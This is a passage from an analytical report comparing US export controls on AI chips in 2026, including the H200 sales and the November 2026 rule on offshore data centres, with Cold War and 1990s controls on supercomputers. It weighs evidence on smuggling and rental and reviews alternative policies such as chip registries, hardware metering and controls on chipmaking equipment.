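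The rule may also face legal challenges. Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centres "significant but contestable". Operators who signed contracts with Chinese customers had reason to rely on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

### The burden on other countries

The Diffusion Rule capped chip imports even for friendly countries with no record of passing them to China. The 2026 rule has no national caps and singles out five countries instead of more than a hundred. But in those five, a local company's supplier needs a licence, while the supplier of an American competitor in the same country may not. This gives the American company an advantage regardless of how carefully either company checks its customers.

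Woodward and Rogoyski see a wider risk for states that depend on American AI. After the sudden loss of Anthropic's models, they argue that access is a privilege the United States can withdraw within days, even from allies. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and run open models on computers they control. Running these models requires chips, though far fewer than building a large model would, so a licence requirement on chips makes it harder for the five countries to follow this advice.

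Supporters of the rule put more weight on the loophole. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said that China had been exploiting such gaps "for years". If Chinese companies can rent unlimited numbers of banned chips, the controls on shipments to China mostly determine where the chips are located.

### How much Chinese developers depend on rented and smuggled chips

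Chinese developers can gain access to controlled chips through rental or smuggling, but only smuggling was illegal before November 2026. Megaspeed's case may involve both. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed broke export law. Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its sites. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has also investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

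*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If these were all H100s, each drawing about 1.5 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, that would be a million chips with a combined TPP of 15.8 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations' middle estimate implies a combined TPP of at most 12 billion for all the chips Huawei makes in 2026, so smuggling on this scale would supply more computing power than a year of Chinese production.

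The public evidence for the figure comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan reports exporting to China. This ratio is weak evidence by itself, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it is shipped next, so a lawful shipment through Malaysia would produce the same gap. The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

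Better evidence comes from the prices of servers that China imported through Indonesia and Malaysia. They averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues consider far too much for ordinary machines. They estimate the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The average price does not show which chips the servers contained, and outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because SemiAnalysis sells the more detailed data behind it. But large numbers of AI servers seem to have reached China this way.

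Demand for rented chips also appears to be large. Most of the H200s that the United States licensed for Chinese companies in 2026 had to stay outside the mainland, and the White House said that Moonshot had used Nvidia servers in Thailand. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That sum would rent about 240,000 chips for three years at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for an H800. Some of that business may not have involved Chinese customers, and the figure does not measure what share of Chinese models developers train abroad.

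Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese companies to do more of their training at home and run their finished models abroad. Running models abroad would be easier to keep below the rule's threshold, since a developer can divide the work among small sites, but training more at home would put more pressure on China's limited supply of training chips.

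### Proposals in Congress

The November rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American officials debated a similar gap in 1985.

A bill by Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access. The House has passed it, but as of early December 2026 it was not law. The bill would let the government regulate the rental of chips as well as their supply, which might include rentals from data centres inside the United States.

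Senators have proposed other measures, according to ABC News. One bill would let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Another would ask the Commerce Department to track chips after export, so that officials could notice if a server sold to Malaysia turned up in China. Tracking would help against smuggling but not against remote rental, because a rented chip stays where the exporter said it would be. A third bill would press allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

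## What the supercomputer and AI chip cases share and where they differ

In both 1987 and 2026, American officials settled an argument over a foreign sale by permitting an existing product. India got the Cray X-MP/14, a step below the X-MP/24 it wanted. Chinese companies became eligible to buy the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. The government did not publish, in either case, a military task that the buyer could do with the better product but not with the permitted one.

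In 1987 officials published no numerical threshold. In 2026 they did, but only after choosing the product. BIS set its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth five weeks after President Trump announced the H200 sales, and a legal note on JD Supra describes the new standard as covering devices "at or below" the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

Earlier thresholds also started from particular products. Goodman and colleagues write that until 1991 the United States and Japan worked from a list of about ten named computers. The 1988 threshold of 160 megaflops equalled the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, which was then 12 years old, and the 2022 threshold sat just below the A100. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department named products again in June 2026, in a letter to Anthropic covering its Mythos and Fable models. A threshold based on a product is easy to negotiate because everyone knows which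 sales it will allow. But the number then depends on what manufacturers sell, and it may have little to do with what the buyer can achieve.

The hardware and the buyers have less in common.

| | Cray X-MP, 1980s | Computers rated in MTOPS, 1991 to 2006 | AI chips, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number measured | No published number until 1988 | Peak arithmetic of one computer | Peak arithmetic of one chip, later also density and memory bandwidth |
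| Units | 109 American-made supercomputers in 1985, outside the Defense Department | 3,330 American exports in fiscal 1997 | 4 to 5 million Nvidia chips expected in 2025 |
| Makers outside the United States | Japan | Japan, Germany and Britain, with similar controls | Huawei, which cannot meet demand |
| Combining | Up to four processors in one cabinet | Clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, with effort | Thousands of chips, by design |
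| Changes to the line | Officials judged each model | Seven revisions from 1993 to 2002 | Main processing threshold unchanged since 2022, but new rules around it in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Study of the buyer's capability | No public study of India's | Nuclear weapons only, finished in 1998 | January 2026 limits not tied to any task |

### One guarded computer and millions of chips

India's X-MP/14 was a single machine at a known address, and American guards could watch who used it. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists "diversion-in-place" as one of four risks of misuse, and gives the example of military programs being run on a supercomputer at a weather research facility. The safeguards in New Delhi addressed this risk, and they stopped some missile engineers at least once.

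The conditions on the H200 apply mostly before delivery, and no American is stationed in the data centre. Officials may also have spent less time on each case. Negotiations over India's first Cray took more than two years. For the H200, three people with knowledge of the matter said that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

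A few diverted machines matter much less in AI than they did in the supercomputer case. William Reinsch estimated in 1998 that a weapons programme might need no more than ten computers. Ten smuggled H200s would do little for a company like DeepSeek, which trained V3 on 2,048 chips. A control that misses 1 per cent of the supply can therefore still hold back an AI developer, even if it fails against a weapons laboratory. But the smuggling that Nanos and colleagues describe is much larger, perhaps equivalent to a million H100s.

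The weather office and the AI industry also pose different risks. Monsoon forecasts were harmless, so the Americans worried that somebody else would run a program on the same computer. With an AI company, the main product is itself the concern, because the company can train a language model for ordinary customers and the armed forces can later use a copy of the same weights. Limiting the buyer to civilian work therefore removed most of the risk from the Cray, but it removes much less from a cluster of H200s.

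Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and test how good they are, which American officials could not do with Chinese or Indian weapons programs in the 1990s. But outsiders lack a count of the chips behind such models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared its own database with a market estimate of China's total AI computing and found that the database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of it. The study suggests that export controls may have encouraged Chinese owners to be more secretive.

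### The 1991 commodity test applied to the H200

The subpanel said a computer product should leave the control list if it met six of eight conditions. This table applies them to the H200.

| Condition | Does the H200 meet it? |
|---|---|
| At least 1 million units made | Yes, if the estimate of 2 million American sales is right |
| Price below $25,000 | Probably not |
| At least two source countries outside CoCom | Not in substance |
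| Mass-market distribution | Yes: server makers resell the chips, and customers order thousands at a time |
| Substitutes | Yes: AMD's MI325X does similar work |
| Smaller than 1 cubic metre | Yes |
| No special qualifications to buy | Yes in the United States, no in China |
| Service not needed, or available elsewhere | Probably, since buyers in China use smuggled chips |

The price depends on the place and the date. In October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost 6 million yuan in China, or about $107,000 per chip at roughly 7 yuan to the dollar. A year earlier, the price was about $36,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the server. Even the lower price is above the subpanel's $25,000 limit, though $25,000 in 1991 was worth roughly $60,000 in today's money. The condition on source countries is also hard to apply, because CoCom no longer exists. Taiwan and China were never members,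 so a literal reading could count both as sources. But the factories in Taiwan follow American rules, so China is the only source beyond American control.

The H200 meets four of the conditions and probably a fifth. It counts as a commodity if the purchase condition refers to American customers, or if the price limit rises with inflation and the 2025 price applies. In either case, the subpanel would have told the government to stop controlling its export.

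The test treats large production as a sign that nobody can control the supply. This made sense for personal computers, which many companies made in many countries. It goes wrong for the H200 because, although Nvidia sells millions of chips, nearly all of them start in the factories of one Taiwanese company. The H200's price in China tripled in a year. Chinese import restrictions probably caused part of the increase, but buyers plainly could not get all the H200s they wanted.

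The test is accurate about what happens after the sale. A chip is small, easy to resell, and works without the manufacturer's engineers. A large data centre is more like the subpanel's "high-walls" products because it is hard to move or hide. This supports controlling installations as well as individual chips, as the November 2026 rule does.

### The Stanford method applied to AI chips

The 1995 Stanford study looked for a threshold between two bounds. The lower bound was the performance of the fastest computer that governments could not keep from countries of concern. The upper bound was the performance needed for the least demanding important military task that required a faster computer than that.

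The lower bound for a control threshold on a single AI chip is at least 12,032 TPP, the rating of Huawei's Ascend 910C. It may be 15,832, the rating of the H200, because Goodman and colleagues assumed that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after its release. The licence threshold of 4,800 is well below both figures, so by the standards of 1995 the government is trying to control chips that it can't control. The limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review is defensible by those standards because it is above both figures.

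This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the 1995 study was about computers that were useful on their own. An AI developer needs thousands of chips, and Huawei cannot make enough. The study also uses a looser standard for success, counting a control as effective if it makes the buyer pay more, wait longer, risk detection or use worse technology. Chinese companies do pay more and wait longer for chips above 4,800 TPP.

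A better lower bound would be the total computing that one Chinese developer can assemble from Huawei, smugglers and foreign data centres, but the figures for this are poor. If a database records between 10 and 20 per cent of China's AI computing, the true total could be anywhere from five to ten times the recorded amount. The database also does not show how the chips are divided among companies.

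The upper bound is even harder to determine, because officials would need a list of dangerous tasks, such as a certain kind of cyberattack, and the least computing needed to train a model capable of each. DeepSeek's reports give the computing used for whole models, not the minimum needed for each task. Without such a list, officials cannot use this method to judge whether 12 million TPP per data centre is too high or too low.

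Growth rates can be used to estimate how fast the gap between the bounds would close. Suppose a task needs 100 times the computing that a Chinese developer can get outside the controls, and that this supply grows by 62.3 per cent a year, the rate at which Del Sozzo and colleagues found Nvidia's chips improving. The developer would have enough computing for the task after 9.5 years. If software also becomes three times as efficient every year, the developer's effective computing grows 4.9-fold a year and the wait falls to 2.9 years. Even with the yearly reviews that the 1995 study recommended, effective computing would grow nearly fivefold between one review and the next.

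AI chips satisfy one of the study's three premises, that a target country can make use of the hardware, more clearly than the supercomputers did. China certainly has the expertise to use AI chips, whereas a country without nuclear test data could gain little from a faster Cray. The premise that governments can control the hardware is more doubtful. Goodman and colleagues warned that it would fail if industry stopped building powerful individual machines and instead combined parts that could not be controlled. AI data centres are combinations of parts, but the most important part is the chip, which is controlled.

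### Three readings of the earlier controls

James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CEPA, treats MTOPS as a warning. He argues that buyers got around the threshold by combining slower chips, and that the government had to keep updating it as chips improved. American controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he says now ranks third in the world. He expects the AI rules to strengthen that industry again, and compares them with American limits on satellites, encryption and drones, which he says created foreign competitors.

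The record supports Lewis's first two points. The government revised its thresholds seven times in nine years, and people built clusters far above the licensing line. His claim about Chinese industry is weaker. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, replies that American chip controls only began to take shape after 2019 and so did not start China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency (FDD 2025). India's experience is mixed too. Delays over the Cray gave its engineers a reason to build PARAM, but Indian institutes kept buying American computers. Lewis also weakens his own case by noting that exported machine tools helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers.

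*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Lind and Mastanduno, draws three lessons from CoCom. Controls that begin with a few critical goods tend to spread to others, because rival economies mix civilian and military work and because politicians want to look tough. Controlled goods also leak to the countries they are meant to be kept from, and allies come to resent rules that cost their companies business.

Lind and Mastanduno present strong evidence of leakage. By the early 1980s, about a thousand Soviet agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Pentagon estimated that the Soviet effort cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. CoCom's own members requested thousands of exceptions a year during the 1970s. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its planned economy could not make good use of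 the technology it obtained. Factory managers had to meet quotas, and new technology put that at risk. Chinese companies do not have this handicap, as DeepSeek's work with the H800 shows.

The lesson about spreading controls fits some of the computer record. The AI rules began with China in 2022, reached 43 more countries a year later and covered most of the world under the Diffusion Rule. But officials also often loosened controls. They raised the MTOPS threshold repeatedly, the Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and the January 2026 rule eased the review of chips that had faced a presumption of denial. American companies wanted those sales, and they pushed against the pressures that Lind and Mastanduno describe.

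Other writers think the Cold War controls succeeded. Goodman and colleagues call the policy on high-performance computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and say countries of concern rarely obtained and used one secretly. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they also describe weak enforcement and mixed results. Only the United States, of CoCom's 17 members, controlled re-exports, and they list a 1983 diversion of VAX computers that helped Soviet missile design. Like Lind and Mastanduno, they blame Soviet disorganisation for much of the waste. A truck factory, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be seeking the same IBM computer.

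These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different goods. Cold War supercomputers were huge, few and dependent on their makers for repairs, so governments could keep track of them. Machine tools and microchips were easier to smuggle. An H200 has military potential, as the supercomputers did, but is as portable as a microchip. The success of the supercomputer controls is therefore good evidence for supervising large installations, but poor evidence that a threshold on small chips will work.

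### The case that AI chips are different

The best reason to expect more from the AI chip controls than from the supercomputer controls is that AI developers can always use more computing power. A warhead simulation of a given size needs a fixed number of operations, so once a computer can run it in reasonable time, a faster one only adds convenience. A larger AI training run, by contrast, produces a better model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which favours strict controls, cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. A country with inferior chips therefore falls behind on each new generation of models, even if it catches up with the last one.

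The correlation probably overstates how much computing power matters, because later models also had better methods and data, and a simple correlation cannot separate these effects. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly make progress through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running models. This objection is weaker against a policy of staying ahead, since a company with more chips can use the same improvements.

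The second part of the argument is that chip manufacturing is concentrated. In the 1990s any buyer could assemble a cluster from workstations sold by many companies. An advanced AI chip needs lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and design software that, FDD argues, China cannot yet make reliably. Chinese companies therefore need more chips, more electricity and larger buildings to get the same performance. The shortage of Huawei chips in 2026 is consistent with this. But the concentration may not last, and Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is getting shorter.

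*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the October 2023 revision appears to have covered the relevant chips, so that smuggling replaced legal workarounds. But Nvidia designed the H20 after the revision and sold it legally in 2024, which contradicts this. The paper argues more convincingly that nobody is likely to train a leading model on many home computers. If so, governments can ignore most of the world's processors and concentrate on data centres.

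*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter limits on access to Nvidia chips and on distillation could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027. If the gap keeps narrowing over the next year or so despite a real fall in smuggling and rentals, the case for the controls will be much weaker.

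### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The moving index that the National Academies suggested in 1991 would control only a top percentage of computers. This addresses the problem that made MTOPS thresholds obsolete, which was that ordinary products improved faster than the thresholds rose. The index suits AI chips badly, because the top 1 per cent of 5 million chips is 50,000, enough for many large clusters. Since a few models make up most sales, the boundary would also probably fall among identical chips. Nor can one index both keep ordinary products free of controls and keep a fixed capability out of reach, because officials have to raise the line as hardware improves to do the first and lower it as software improves to do the second.

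Automatic expiry ends old rules that officials would otherwise leave in place. The subpanel's periods ran from two years for goods priced at $4,000 to ten years at $1 million, with no formula for prices in between. On a logarithmic price scale, a $36,000 chip would get about five years, so one controlled since October 2022 would be released around the end of 2027. A server with eight of these chips would get about eight years, so exporters and officials would argue over whether the product is the chip or the server. Expiry is risky for goods that buyers can combine. If software efficiency tripled every year, a chip released after five years could do the training work that took 243 such chips when the control began.

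A limit on total quantity addresses clustering directly. The United States has tried this with the 50 per cent cap on shipments of each chip to China and the threshold of 12 million TPP for data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much lower threshold for a treaty, which would cover any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. The paper puts the computing capacity of 16 H100s at 253,184 TPP. Five B300s would exceed that figure, and the American data-centre threshold is 47 times as high.

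Any such limit requires governments to know where the chips are. Galeev and Sastry support a chip registry, an idea they take from Erich Grunewald and Michael Aird, because BIS does not know where exported chips go. A registry would help against smuggling and buyers who split a cluster among several sites. It would have to start with new chips, though, and many older chips are held by people with no reason to report them.

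No performance threshold can separate peaceful from military work, because both can use the same computing speed. Controls on use address this weakness. The subpanel already suggested remote monitoring and a "shut off" mechanism in 1991, but it advised against relying on such controls where violations would be hard to detect. Violations in a private data centre in China would be hard to detect.

Newer technology might change that. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to working. Cloud companies already keep billing and power records that could reveal a large training run. In one set of tests, a program identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has properly tested it against customers who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would be harder to fool, but they would not cover chips already in use. Ansari cites an estimate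 that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

The remaining option, controlling chipmaking equipment, addresses foreign availability. The subpanel exempted controls on such equipment from automatic expiry. The Pentagon had taken a similar approach in the 1970s, when it began to emphasize manufacturing know-how over finished goods. Controlling equipment makes even more sense for AI chips, since so few companies build the most advanced chipmaking machines.

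Equipment controls depend on allies, particularly the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lose sales. The targeted country can also adapt to them. Lind and Mastanduno write that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not buy the most advanced lithography machines and used older ones to make Huawei's AI chips, with fewer usable chips from each batch. Huawei is now trying to build its own lithography machines. If it succeeds, thresholds on American chips will become much less effective. Until then, equipment controls limit how many chips China can make, but not how many it can smuggle or rent.
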